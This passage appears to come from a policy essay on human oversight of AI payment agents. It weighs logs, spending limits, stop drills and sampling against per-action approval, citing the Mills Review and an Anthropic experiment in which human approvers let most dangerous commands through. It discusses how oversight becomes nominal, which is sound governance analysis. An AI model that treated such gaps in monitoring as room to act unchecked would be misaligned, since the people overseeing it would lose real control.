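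A firm's records can also be evidence against it. Suppose its log shows that an employee approved 10,000 payments in a day at two seconds each and refused none. This suggests that the employee clicked "approve" without reading the payments. A record of 300 careful reviews, including the faults that the reviewer found and what the firm did about them, would be better evidence of oversight.

### Is this still human oversight?

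A critic could say that all this is a lack of oversight under a new name. If nobody sees payment number 600,000, nobody oversees it, even if the firm calls its dashboard oversight. An "observer" can be an employee who looks at a weekly total, and a named senior manager may just take the blame for a system that nobody controls. Ben Green's criticism of policies that give false assurance also applies here, because a long list of limits and logs can make a firm feel safe when it is not.

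The Mills Review partly supports the critic. It acknowledges that meaningful human control is likely to be hard to demonstrate when people only observe. It also recommends that the FCA develop its own AI only as far as the approver role, so that human supervisors keep making the key decisions. It seems fair to ask why consumers should accept less human involvement in their payments than the regulator would accept in its own work.

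Part of the answer is that the FCA makes relatively few decisions about whether to intervene in a firm, and each can do serious harm. A wrong $2 payment usually does very little harm, and checking it by hand costs more than it saves. People have also long accepted control over a process as a form of oversight. A finance director chooses the suppliers, checks the bank statements and can cancel a Direct Debit, but doesn't approve each payment. The critic's alternative is to have people approve each action, but in Anthropic's experiment, people who had to do this let most of the dangerous commands through.

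This reply works only if people use their control. A firm should be able to say who chose each limit, when they last changed it and why. It should also know how long its staff took to stop the agents in the last drill, and what they did about the last fault they found by sampling. If the limits have stayed the same for two years while spending has tripled, and nobody has ever tested the stop mechanism, the critic is right about that firm.

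The reply also doesn't cover decisions that deserve individual attention. Suppose the hypothetical firm's agent decides whether to pay freelancers, and withholds $900 from one because it wrongly judges the work poor. A spending limit won't catch the mistake, because the agent has spent too little. A random sample of 3,000 of the day's million decisions would almost certainly miss it. The freelancer needs someone at the firm who can look at the work, overrule the agent and release the money.
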